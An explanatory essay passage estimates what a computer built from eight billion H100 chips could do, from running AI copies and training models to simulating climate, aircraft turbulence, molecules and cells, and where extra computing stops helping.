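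The world might not have enough work for 50 billion AIs. Shiller expects AI companions and other social products to be the most numerous digital minds in the median case, and demand for them is limited by the human population. Demand for white-collar replacements and participants in simulations isn't limited in this way, so they account for most of the very high numbers in his estimates. Currently, computing is scarcer than work for AIs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the supply of tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold.

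### More copies, faster copies or larger models

The owner could use the same computing in other ways:

usable FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy × copies

| Choice | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies | 10^12 | 10 | 50 billion |
| Copies 100 times faster | 10^12 | 1,000 | 500 million |
| A model 100 times larger | 10^14 | 10 | 500 million |
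| Larger and faster | 10^14 | 1,000 | 5 million |

Running many copies is best for work that splits into separate jobs, such as answering customers or checking tax returns, while running faster copies is better when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. At 100 times normal speed, a copy does a year of thinking in under four days. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much work can be done in parallel could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers, which is a reason to prefer fewer, faster ones.

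But making each AI faster is harder than running more of them. At 1,000 tokens per second, the chips must read a terabyte of parameters 1,000 times per second, which takes the memory bandwidth of about 300 H100s. If the model has 100 layers, the chips have 10 microseconds for each one, including the time to exchange results. AI 2027 gets its 50-fold speed mostly by assuming chips designed for running models.

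A larger model may solve problems that a smaller one couldn't, no matter how many copies worked on them. But if the training data grow in proportion to the model, a model 100 times larger takes 10,000 times as much computing to train. The extra ability may also become cheap fairly soon. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, so developers could often get similar results from a much smaller model a year or two later. It probably makes sense to use large models for a few hard problems and small ones for everything else.

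### An economy of brain emulations

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a workforce of emulated human brains, or "ems". An em's ability would not be in doubt, since a faithful copy of a good accountant could do accounts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Hanson predicted that computers as capable as brains would be cheaper than brains and would take over nearly every job. He thought the economy might then double every month, because factories can make computers quickly. Humans would have to retire, but they would own most of the capital, so collectively they would get rich very fast. He expected such computers within about a century if emulation works, and in two to four centuries if it doesn't.

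The all-humanity machine could run only eight million ems at normal speed if each brain took 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to simulate individual spikes, and only 800 if each took 10^22, enough to follow voltages inside each cell. Computing now costs about $1 an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s, so an em would have to earn $1,000 an hour to cover its computing at the lower level of detail and $10 million at the higher one. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, these figures would fall to $1 and $10,000. Hanson's claim that ems would undercut human workers therefore depends on how much biological detail they need.

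Doubling every month is also much faster than anything the computing industry has done. It would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year, while a new chip factory takes three years or more to build. Ems running at high speed could design a better factory quickly, but building it would still involve pouring concrete and waiting for it to set. Hanson's forecast is for people collectively, but those who live on their wages and own little capital would lose their income. They would share in the growth only if governments or owners gave them part of it.

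### A year of training

At peak speed, the machine would perform about 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP in a year. That is 500,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, one of the largest training runs with a published estimate, and about 1,250 times the compute of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The machine could repeat Grok 4's training in 63 seconds. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of peak speed, so three minutes would be more realistic, and the total for the year would be about 8 × 10^31 FLOP.

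Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of data, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the machine could train a model with 1.4 × 10^15 parameters on 2.9 × 10^16 tokens in a year at peak speed.

Epoch AI has estimated the supply of high-quality training text at about 300 trillion tokens, a hundredth of what the run would need, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The machine could train a suitably sized model on all of it in under an hour.

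Developers can train on the same text more than once, add video and sound, or have models write new material. At 5 × 10^11 tokens per second, the machine could write another 300 trillion tokens in ten minutes, but it is harder to produce text that teaches a model something. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so a model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that work. But a model can't find out how a new drug affects patients just by generating text.

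Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that data can keep pace with the other trends until 2030. It considers investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy more credible reasons for a slowdown. That is a fair reply to people who expect a lack of text to stop AI progress soon. But by the 20-token rule, a year-long training run on the all-humanity machine would need about 35 times as much data as the largest run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

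### Kokotajlo's five projects

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could build with 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing but no new ideas. He imagined that computers magically became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. A project that used 10^23 FLOP, like the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, could then use 10^35. He described five things that AI developers might do with that much computing by the end of 2020.

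| Project | FLOP needed | Time on the all-humanity machine at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | 10^34 | 40 years |
| Amp(GPT-7) | 10^35 | 400 years |
| Crystal Nights | 10^41, or 10^35 with shortcuts | 400 million years, or 400 years |
| Skunkworks | 10^12 times one ordinary simulation | 5 months, if that simulation takes 10^20 FLOP |
| Neuromorph | 10^35 | 400 years |

**OmegaStar** would be a game-playing program the size of a human brain. It would be ten million times larger than AlphaStar, which had only about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. Kokotajlo estimated that OmegaStar could learn StarCraft with at most 10^30 FLOP, which would take the machine a day and a half. He also imagined training it on all 30,000 games in the Steam store, in the hope that it would learn skills that carry over between games. The machine could train it on about 250 of them in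 a year.

**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and is trained on the same number of pieces of text, audio and video. People would use it to build a library of functions, such as splitting a question into parts or checking a claim, which would call one another like departments in a bureaucracy. Developers would run 50,000 of these bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copy the best with variations, and repeat this 50,000 times. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post noticed that it counted six FLOP per parameter for running the model, when two are enough, but also assumed that each call uses only one token. With 100 tokens per call and two FLOP per parameter, the process would take 5 × 10^36 FLOP, or 20,000 years on the machine.

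**Crystal Nights** would evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world. Kokotajlo took his estimate of 10^41 FLOP from Cotra's report on biological anchors, so he had to cut the computation a millionfold. He suggested starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the food big brains need, raising the mutation rate and rewarding creatures for solving puzzles. These shortcuts are plausible, but he could only guess how much computation they would save. He guessed that starting with land animals would save one or two of the six orders of magnitude he needed.

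**Skunkworks** would use an evolutionary search to design machines. A similar search had already designed antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft. Kokotajlo proposed testing 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations, with each simulation using a million times more computing than an ordinary one. Skunkworks is the only one of the five projects that would clearly fit in a year. An ordinary simulation of 10^20 FLOP takes an H100 about a day, and the full search, which needs a trillion times as much computing, would take the whole machine five months. Kokotajlo was not sure the results would be a big deal. An aerospace engineer commented that many problems are limited by a lack of experimental data, for instance on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity.

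**Neuromorph** would scan a brain, fill in the missing details at random and simulate it for a year to see whether it learned anything. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a simulated year takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Kokotajlo rounded up to 10^25. He wanted 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains. In a year, the machine could run only one generation of 80 million brains at normal speed. To run 9,000 generations of 9,000 brains in that year, it would have to simulate each brain at 9,000 times normal speed. Such simulations typically update every neuron each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so the chips would have 11 nanoseconds per update. Light travels about three metres in that time, and each brain would be spread over some 900,000 H100s. Kokotajlo's trillionfold speed-up would not let signals travel between chips faster than light.

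### Objections, and what has happened since 2021

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2020 in his scenario. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%, since 10^35 FLOP was roughly her median for training such a system with the knowledge of 2020. He thought this was their most important disagreement. He calculated that someone who agreed with Cotra on everything else but answered 80% should move their median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

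A reviewer of the post liked its question but was unconvinced by its answers. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computing it needs. The reviewer thought they should also start with a fixed amount of computing and ask how best to use it, because there may be an easier way to get the same result. The reviewer complained that the five projects describe their inputs but leave readers to imagine the results. With GPT-3's training budget, developers could already have evolved 1,600 small bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, but nobody had, so the reviewer asked why 50,000 should succeed.

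Kokotajlo accepted that he had left out much of the argument, partly to save space and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. He based his case on the steady improvement of AI models as developers made them larger. He reasoned that if AlphaStar was already very good at one game, a far larger program trained the same way should be very good at many.

Researchers could use a year on the all-humanity machine to do 500,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's, each testing a different idea, instead of training one enormous model. This would avoid the shortage of text, and they might well learn more.

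The AI researcher Rohin Shah made a more specific objection to Neuromorph. He asked why nobody had used the same procedure on roundworms if it would work for humans. A roundworm has 302 neurons, and simulating 100 generations of 100 brains, each for a day, would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo answered that a worm's genes may specify each neuron individually, which would make worms harder to simulate for their size. Shah replied, more persuasively, that a task 100 times harder would still cost only $300. Kokotajlo himself thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to work, though still more likely than not.

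*Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* argued that the post matters only if a trillionfold increase in compute could arrive soon. Kokotajlo denied assuming that. He reasoned that if 10^35 FLOP would very probably be enough for transformative AI, much smaller amounts, which developers will reach first, have a fair chance of being enough too. He expected transformative AI by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude were sufficient with the ideas of 2020.

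Developers have covered a good part of that distance. Grok 4's training run was about 1,600 times larger than GPT-3's, and algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2025, or about 240-fold in total. Together these gains exceed five and a half orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that improvement would level off within six orders of magnitude, and so far it hasn't. Models now write programs, call tools and divide work among copies of themselves, much as he described for Amp. But nothing comparable to the industrial revolution has happened yet, so the first five or so orders of magnitude were probably not enough by themselves.

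If the gain in algorithms applies at this scale, a training run that needed 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods would need about 4 × 10^32 with 2025 methods, which the all-humanity machine could perform in less than two years at peak speed. Better training methods don't reduce the computation needed to simulate neurons or evolution. For training a large model, though, the machine would come close to Kokotajlo's compute budget, and his published estimate of 90% and Cotra's of 50% give a rough idea of the odds that it could train a transformative one. Both forecasts assume that developers could find enough useful data.

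## Simulating weather, materials and living cells

Moravec expected the owners of large computers to save them for physical problems, and the fastest public supercomputers still do a lot of this work. A typical simulation divides space into grid cells and time into steps, then applies the laws of physics to every cell at every step. It can use almost any amount of computing, because users can always make the cells smaller, simulate a longer period, or repeat the run from slightly different starting conditions to see how much the results vary.

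### Weather and climate

A global weather model divides the atmosphere into columns, each with many layers. Halving the distance between columns quadruples their number. It also halves the time step, because winds and waves must cross no more than about one cell per step. The computing needed therefore rises eightfold, or 16-fold if the layers are also made half as thick. Using a grid ten times finer, simulating a period ten times longer and doing ten runs instead of one would together take at least 100,000 times as much computing.

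In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) describe one of the highest-resolution global simulations so far. They ran the climate model ICON with columns 1.25 kilometres apart on 20,480 Nvidia GH200 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER. The model included the atmosphere, land, vegetation, ocean and carbon cycle, and it simulated 145.7 days for each day of running time. Compared with ICON's 10-kilometre version, it had 64 times as many columns and took steps of 10 seconds instead of 75. This required 480 times as much work, close to the 512 times expected from halving the column spacing three times.

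The run won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, an award for supercomputing. It is fast enough to simulate a decade per month, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing*. But the measured speed comes from a test that covered only three simulated hours, left out start-up time and saved no results along the way, so long runs will probably be somewhat slower.

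The table compares it with other recent runs. The last column uses the eightfold rule to estimate each model's speed at 1.25 kilometres on the same hardware.

| Model | Spacing | Hardware | Simulated days per day | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICAM | 3.5 km | 26% of Fugaku | about 365 | 17 |
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | 87% of Frontier | 458 | 26 |
| ICON without the carbon cycle | 1.25 km | 95% of LUMI | 69 | 69 |
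| SD3 | 1.5 km | 24,576 Chinese accelerators | 205.7 | 119 |
| ICON, full Earth system | 1.25 km | 85% of JUPITER | 145.7 | 145.7 |

The figures for SD3, a finalist for the 2026 climate prize, are peak speeds from 赵 (2026), *2026年度戈登·贝尔气候建模奖发布，中国企业首次入围*. A version of NICAM has also run on a 0.22-kilometre grid using half of Fugaku, but Klocke and colleagues could not find its speed. Everyday climate work uses coarser grids. ECMWF's *DestinE's Climate Change Adaptation Digital Twin shortlisted for the ACM Gordon Bell* describes simulations of 1990 to 2050 at five kilometres.

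Finer grids add detail and can also replace approximations with direct simulation. A model with 40-kilometre spacing has to represent thunderstorms with statistical formulas, while a one-kilometre model can simulate the larger ones. Low clouds over the ocean, a major source of uncertainty in climate projections, depend on air movements only tens of metres across.

The all-humanity machine, built from 8 billion H100s, would have about 390,000 times as many chips as ICON used. The chips are comparable because the GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The machine could match ICON's speed with a grid spacing of 17 metres if the simulated atmosphere kept its 90 layers, or 50 metres if the layers became thinner in proportion to the spacing.

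The time steps would be the first problem. ICON took about 69 milliseconds to compute each 10-second step. A 50-metre model would need 0.4-second steps, and would have to compute each in under three milliseconds to keep the same speed. Each chip would also have only a twenty-fifth as many cells, and Klocke and colleagues found that chips are already hard to keep busy with about two-thirds of the load they had in the record run. If each step still took 69 milliseconds, the 50-metre model would simulate only six days per day. It would then need only a twenty-fifth of the machine, which could run 25 such simulations at once.

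### Why AI chips suit this work badly

Most simulation programs use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. For example, if the air in one grid cell of a weather model is at 290 kelvin and warming by one degree a day, it warms by about 0.0001 degrees in each 10-second step. In the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats, neighbouring values near 290 are 0.25 apart, so each step would round back to 290 and the air would never warm. At 32 bits they are 0.00003 apart, which is just close enough to register the change, but with a noticeable rounding error. Neural networks tolerate such errors much better.

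AI chips are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. According to Klocke and colleagues, the Swiss supercomputer Alps reaches 4.35 × 10^17 FLOP/s on a standard 64-bit benchmark with 10,752 GH200s. That is about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip, a twenty-fifth of an H100's 16-bit peak. With the same slowdown, the all-humanity machine would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s at 64 bits.

Memory bandwidth lowers the achievable speed much further for weather models, which do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. Suppose a program performs two operations per 64-bit number and uses half of the memory bandwidth, about the share that ICON's most demanding part achieved. An H100 would then reach about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the whole machine would reach 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, less than a two-thousandth of its headline speed.

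Newer AI chips are even less suited to 64-bit work. Nvidia's B300 has roughly a fiftieth of the H100's 64-bit speed. This would hardly affect a weather model, which spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, but it would badly slow programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number. In a talk on supercomputing trends, Larry Kaplan said he expected low-precision speeds to keep growing faster than 64-bit ones. He warned that giving up 64-bit arithmetic everywhere would make programs more complex.

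Some supercomputers are still designed mainly for science. Each processor in LineShine, a Chinese example, performs up to 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits and has 4 terabytes per second of fast memory bandwidth, according to *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026). Even so, at peak speed the processor can fetch only one byte for every 15 operations.

### Turbulence around an aircraft

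Air flowing past a wing breaks into eddies, which break into smaller ones until viscosity turns the motion of the smallest into heat. The size of the smallest eddies depends on the Reynolds number, Re, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. It equals U × L ÷ ν, where U is the flow's speed, L is the size of the largest eddies and ν is the air's viscosity divided by its density.

Large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a rate of about U³/L per kilogram of air. Viscosity stops the process at a size of about (ν³ ÷ energy rate)^(1/4). Combining the two gives

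smallest eddy ÷ largest eddy ≈ Re^(−3/4)

A direct simulation has to include the smallest eddies. The number of points it needs in each of three directions therefore grows as Re^(3/4), where Re is the Reynolds number, so the total number of points grows as Re^(9/4). The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), so the total computation grows as Re³. Raising the Reynolds number tenfold takes 1,000 times as much computation.

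The computing required rises even faster near a solid surface. Lecture slides from KTH, a university in Stockholm, estimate that going from a model aircraft to a full-sized one raises the Reynolds number 50-fold and the computing a millionfold, compared with 125,000-fold under the cube rule. According to *A primer on DNS*, direct simulation gives complete knowledge of a flow but requires too much computing to be a general design tool.

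Engineers therefore calculate some of the turbulence and approximate the rest. In *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (2000), Spalart, who worked at Boeing, estimated when each approach would be ready for a whole airliner or car. By "ready" he meant possible for a showcase project, with everyday industrial use coming later.

| Approach | What it calculates | Grid points | Time steps | Ready |
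|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady averages | Average flow only | 10^7 | 10^3 | 1990 |
| Detached-eddy simulation | Large eddies away from surfaces | 10^8 | 10^4 | 2000 |
| Large-eddy simulation | Large eddies nearly everywhere | 3 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^6 | 2045 |
| Quasi-direct simulation | Nearly all eddies | 10^15 | 2 × 10^7 | 2070 |
| Direct simulation | All eddies | 10^16 | 5 × 10^7 | 2080 |

Computers have improved much faster than Spalart assumed. He assumed that a very demanding calculation in 2000 needed 10^15 FLOP, and he expected computing power to grow fivefold every five years. That implies about 4 × 10^18 FLOP for such a calculation in 2026. LineShine could do that many in two seconds, since it performs 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the 64-bit benchmark, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026). His starting point was also low, since the fastest computer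 of 2000 could do 10^15 FLOP in under ten minutes.

Large-eddy simulation is already possible, well before 2045, at least in a form that needs less computation. *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* reports simulations that take about a day on GPUs and describes the method as nearly ready for industrial design. But it compared its results with a wind-tunnel experiment, and such experiments usually have lower Reynolds numbers than aircraft in flight.

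The date for direct simulation of an aircraft depends mostly on how many points it needs. Spalart's figure of 10^16 points requires 5 × 10^26 FLOP if each point takes 1,000 FLOP per step, which is roughly what his dates imply. That is about as many operations as Grok 4's training run, though at higher precision. LineShine's memory could supply data for about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s of this kind of work, so the simulation would take it about 800 years. If supercomputers improved at the rate Spalart assumed, one could finish the simulation within a year by about 2047.

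Spalart (2012) gave 10^20 points for a Boeing wing. That would take about 10^32 FLOP, which the same calculation puts at about 2085. Spalart himself kept the 2080 date, but now as the date when Boeing would be using the method in service. The KTH slides give 10^17 points and suggest 2055, with a question mark, assuming that computing power doubles every 18 months.

### Electrons in molecules and materials

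To predict how a molecule reacts, chemists need to know how its electrons behave together. The exact method considers every way of arranging the electrons among the available orbitals, each of which holds at most one electron of each spin. With n electrons in n orbitals, half of each spin, the number of arrangements is

(number of ways to choose n/2 orbitals from n)²

Twenty electrons have 3.4 × 10^10 possible arrangements, which a few AI chips could store. Forty electrons have 1.9 × 10^22, which would fill the all-humanity machine's memory more than 200 times. LineShine has enough memory to list the arrangements for about 28 electrons, and the all-humanity machine for about 36.

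Approximate methods scale far better. The next table assumes that the all-humanity machine is 150,000 times as fast as LineShine at 64-bit arithmetic.

| Method | Growth of cost with number of electrons, N | What 150,000 times the computing allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-scaling density functional theory | N | 150,000 times as many electrons |
| Standard density functional theory | N³ | 53 times as many |
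| Coupled cluster, a common high-accuracy method | N⁷ | 5.5 times as many |
| Exact | about 4^N | 8 or 9 more electrons |

Density functional theory saves computing by working with the overall density of electrons instead of tracking each one. The linear-scaling version saves more by assuming that distant parts of a material barely affect one another. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT* applied it to 100 million atoms, which in silicon would form a cube about 0.13 micrometres wide. With 150,000 times as much computing, the cube could be about seven micrometres wide, roughly the size of a red blood cell. That would be enough to include many of the defects and boundaries that determine a material's strength, but the method's approximations would remain.

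Ten researchers in China won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize for a calculation that needed high accuracy. They studied FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. Researchers had often cited it as a problem that would need a quantum computer. A common model of FeMoco has 54 electrons in 54 orbitals, or about 4 × 10^30 arrangements, so any method for an ordinary computer must leave out nearly all of them. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) had already reported a calculation of this model on an ordinary computer in January. The prizewinners went beyond the cluster's resting state to the intermediate stages of the reaction, according to 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*.

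The prizewinning program ran on LineShine at 1.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 59% of the machine's peak. With mixed precision it reached 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Some chemistry programs can therefore use fast low-precision arithmetic if programmers redesign them. But because the number of arrangements grows exponentially, better methods probably contributed more than faster machines to simulating FeMoco.

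### The femtosecond problem

Molecular dynamics simulates atoms as they push and pull on one another. Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (10^-14 seconds), so a simulation has to take steps of only a femtosecond or two. Simulating one second of a cell's life takes about 10^15 steps. The steps must run in sequence, because the forces at each step depend on where the previous step left the atoms.

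More chips can share the atoms, but each step still has to wait for the one before it. Anton 3, a computer built for molecular dynamics, takes about a microsecond per step for a small protein. At that pace, simulating one second takes 32 years. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a machine spread across several buildings could not pass a signal from end to end within one step.

This limit matters because much of biology is slow by molecular standards. According to a report on exascale computing from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, many protein events last between a millisecond and a second, orders of magnitude longer than simulations at the time could cover. If each step takes one microsecond to compute, simulating a millisecond takes 12 days, which is manageable. Researchers can also run many short simulations in parallel and combine them statistically, but this works only if the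 short runs capture the rare events that matter.

The simplest cells have fewer atoms than the machine has chips. JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists stripped down to fewer than 500 genes, has around six billion atoms. Simulating one second of its life takes 10^15 steps, or 6 × 10^28 FLOP at 10,000 FLOP per atom per step. Molecular programs can do most of their calculations at 32-bit precision, so the machine might sustain 10^23 FLOP/s and do this arithmetic in a week. But the simulation would still take at least 32 years, because the steps must run one after another.

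Biologists avoid this by leaving out the atoms. Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has simulated a complete division cycle of JCVI-syn3A, which lasts about 105 minutes. Their model uses measured reaction rates to track how molecules move around the cell and react. Simulations like this need only a few GPUs and several days, so measuring the rates is often harder than running the model. As with brain emulation, the computing required depends mainly on how much detail is necessary.

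### Lists of uses for a zettaflops machine

*Petaflops, Exaflops, and Zettaflops for Science and Defense* (DeBenedictis, 2005), prepared for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, lists several uses for much larger computers. The most demanding is climate simulation, and the estimate for it comes from scientists at three national laboratories. It starts with the speed of the computer clusters then in use and multiplies it by the increase needed for each improvement the scientists wanted.

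| Improvement | Factor | FLOP/s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters in use | | 10^10 |
| Finer grid | 10,000 | 10^14 |
| More complete model | 100 | 10^16 |
| Better treatment of small-scale processes | 100 | 10^18 |
| Longer runs | 100 | 10^20 |
| More runs and scenarios | 10 | 10^21 |

The whole climate programme would need a total of one zettaflops, or 10^21 FLOP/s. That total could be ten times higher or lower, because the factor for a finer grid is that uncertain. The estimate starts from the speed the clusters achieved in practice, about 5% of their peak, so it should be compared with the 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s that the all-humanity machine could sustain on a weather model. The programme would use about a third of that capacity.

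DeBenedictis also described a shutter, half a millimetre across, that could melt if it overheated. At that scale heat doesn't spread in the usual way, so the simulation has to follow individual packets of vibration. Finishing one run overnight would need 10^19 FLOP/s, and finding the best width for the shutter's spokes would need 10^20. His list also included fusion plasmas and a NASA proposal for computers fast enough to keep up with an engineer's thinking.

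Two years later, Simon, Bailey and colleagues (2007), in *Applications and Algorithms Working Group*, listed climate, personalised medicine, fusion, astrophysics, decision making and materials as uses for zettascale computing. A 2023 National Academies review, commissioned by the US government, looked at computing after exascale for nuclear weapons work. It concluded that the need for computing would keep growing, while the commercial market was moving towards AI and cloud services and away from what weapons scientists need.

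These lists come from people who wanted larger computers, so they are better evidence of what scientists could use than of what anyone would pay for.

The table below gives rough running times on the all-humanity machine. They are based on a speed of 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^23 FLOP/s for the two molecular problems. The last column gives the time for the sequential steps alone, at one millisecond per step, or one microsecond for the molecular problems.

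| Problem | FLOP | Time for the arithmetic | Time for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of climate at 1.25 km | 2 × 10^21 | 1 second | 1 hour |
| One year of climate at 50 m, with thinner layers | 8 × 10^26 | 3 days | 22 hours |
| Sandia's shutter, one optimisation | 4 × 10^24 | 25 minutes | not given |
| Airliner, large-eddy simulation | 2 × 10^21 | 1 second | 1.5 hours |
| Airliner, direct simulation, 10^16 points | 5 × 10^26 | 2 days | 14 hours |
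| Wing, direct simulation, 10^20 points | 10^32 | 1,000 years | 12 days |
| Protein in water, 100,000 atoms, one second | 10^24 | 10 seconds | 32 years |
| Minimal cell, every atom, one second | 6 × 10^28 | 1 week | 32 years |

A simulation takes at least as long as the longer of the two times. More computing would help with the 50-metre climate model and direct simulations of aircraft, but a single long molecular simulation needs faster steps. The 10^20-point wing simulation would also need several times as much memory as the machine has.

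### Learned models in place of simulations

A neural network can learn to predict a simulation's result without working through every step. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on about four decades of weather data and makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. 赵 reports that SD3 takes 85 minutes on 12 computing nodes for a ten-day forecast at 12 kilometres, and that similar foreign systems need about 288 nodes. GraphCast's grid is more than twice as coarse, which explains some of the difference in computing, but far from all of it. ECMWF, the European weather centre, has run a learned model alongside its physical one since 2025.

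Researchers are trying the same approach for climate. KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, describes an emulator that generates hourly climate data and was a finalist for the Gordon Bell climate prize. Climate projections are harder to test than weather forecasts, because nobody can yet compare a projection for 2100 with the actual climate that year. A network trained on the present climate may also fail in a much warmer one.

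Learned models reduce the computing needed for routine forecasts. Forecasters can use some of the computing saved to run many more forecasts and estimate uncertainty better, although chaos limits how far ahead they can predict. If each forecast needs a thousandth of the computing, total use falls unless people make a thousand times as many forecasts.

Learned models need examples to train on. Weather models train on decades of observations, which a physical model has turned into a complete record of the atmosphere. No such record exists for a future climate or for a material nobody has made, so simulations must supply the examples. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains more than 100 million density functional calculations, which took about six billion processor-core hours to compute. It is meant for training models that would make most such calculations unnecessary.

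Routine simulation will most likely shrink while the most accurate and computationally demanding kinds grow. Whether total demand for simulation rises depends on how many later predictions one set of simulations can support. In weather forecasting, one set can support millions, so demand could well fall. Demand seems more likely to rise in chemistry, where each new class of molecule may need new simulations.

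Scientists currently get a very small share of the world's computing. JUPITER, the machine that ran ICON, has 23,536 chips, about 0.16% as many as the 15 million H100-equivalents sold for AI. Physical simulation could use all of the all-humanity machine's capacity indefinitely, but the people running simulations would have to outbid everyone who wants to run AI on the same chips.

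## Where more computing stops helping

The amount people would bid for time on the machine depends on how much extra computing helps with their problem. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in computing, or about ten doublings, in seven cases.

| Problem | What 1,000 times the computing buys |
|---|---|
| Checking tax returns | 1,000 times as many returns |
| A job that is 99% parallel | The same job 91 times faster |
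| Simulating the atmosphere | A grid 5.6 times finer in every direction |
| Training a language model | Avoidable error 2.8 times smaller |
| Playing chess | About 730 more rating points |
| Guessing a secret key | A key 10 bits longer |
| Forecasting the weather | A few more days at most |

Only the tax returns benefit fully from more computing, because each one is a separate job. The chess figure comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In chess, ten times more computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo rating scale. At that rate, a program with a thousand times more computing power than its opponent would be expected to score about 98% of the points in a match.

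Thompson and colleagues found that in all five fields, computing has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. They attribute 49% to 94% of the variation in performance to computing power, which is probably too high because algorithms and measurements improved over the same years. The pattern can't continue forever. At the oil company BP, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a 43-point rise in the percentage of exploratory wells that struck oil, after allowing for oil getting harder to find, and that percentage can't pass 100.

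### Guessing a key

AES, the most widely used encryption standard, can use a 128-bit key, which is one of 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one by one. The blog post *moores law and brute force for aes* (2014) repeats an estimate from the magazine EE Times that assumes 1,000 FLOP per key. On that assumption, the all-humanity machine could try 8 × 10^21 keys per second and would need 1.3 billion years to try them all. The conversion is rough because encryption works on bits, not floating-point numbers. By comparison, all the world's Bitcoin-mining hardware in 2026 would need about nine billion years, according to *AES 128 is just fine in a post-quantum world*.

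Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. In a year, the machine could try every 97-bit key, and a machine 1,000 times faster could try every 107-bit key. A defender can move from 128-bit to 256-bit keys with a little extra work, so an attacker can't keep up by buying more computers.

A better method can solve problems that more computing can't. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda cites an estimate that a large enough quantum computer could break a common type of public-key encryption in minutes by exploiting its mathematical structure. AES has no known structure of that kind. The best quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, still needs about 2^64 guesses, made one after another. Dividing the search among 65,536 quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster. Valsorda calculates that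 finishing in ten years would take 140 trillion quantum computers.

### Jobs that have to wait for earlier steps

Ordinary programs also have parts that must run in sequence. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this limits the gain from extra processors. If a share p of the work can be sped up s times and the rest can't, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 99 hours of a 100-hour job can be divided among processors, using 1,000 times as many processors cuts those 99 hours to about six minutes. The remaining hour of sequential work takes as long as before, so the whole job runs about 91 times faster. Another thousandfold increase saves only about six more minutes. If a tenth of a job is sequential, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

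Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia, argued in 1988 that people with more computing power usually run a bigger job instead. A weather office with a faster computer, for example, uses a finer grid and still publishes its forecast at six o'clock. The extra work is nearly all parallel, so adding processors can keep increasing the amount of work done in an hour long after it has stopped making the original job finish sooner.

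### The forecast limit

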